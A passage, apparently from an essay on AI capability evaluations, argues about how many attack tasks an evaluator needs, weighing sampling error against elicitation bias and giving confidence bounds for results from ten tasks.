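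The objection is right that an evaluator with a thousand easy questions and a limited budget should spend it on better tasks and better elicitation rather than on another thousand questions. The formula for total error also shows when to stop adding tasks. In the example of the model that succeeds at 30% of real attacks, the standard error shrinks to the size of the five-point bias at roughly 80 tasks, and after that further tasks of the same kind reduce the total error less and less.

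But ten tasks are far fewer than 80, so sampling error is still likely to be large in the smallest evaluations, even if other errors are larger. The errors also don't cancel out. If poor tools hid part of the model's ability, the true success rate after ten failures could be even higher than 26%.

Small samples also make the other errors harder to find. To learn whether better tools matter, an evaluator has to compare results with and without them. With ten tasks, the evaluator could miss even a doubling of the model's success rate. Detecting an increase from 20% to 40% with 80% power takes about 80 attempts with each set of tools if the two sets are tried on different tasks, or about 50 if they are tried on the same tasks and the results differ on 30% of them.

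Realistic tasks are most valuable when the model succeeds at them. Three successes in ten realistic attacks show that the model can carry out such attacks, and that its success rate is at least 9%, with 95% confidence. Ten failures in ten attacks rule out only success rates above 26% at the same confidence level, however realistic the attacks were.
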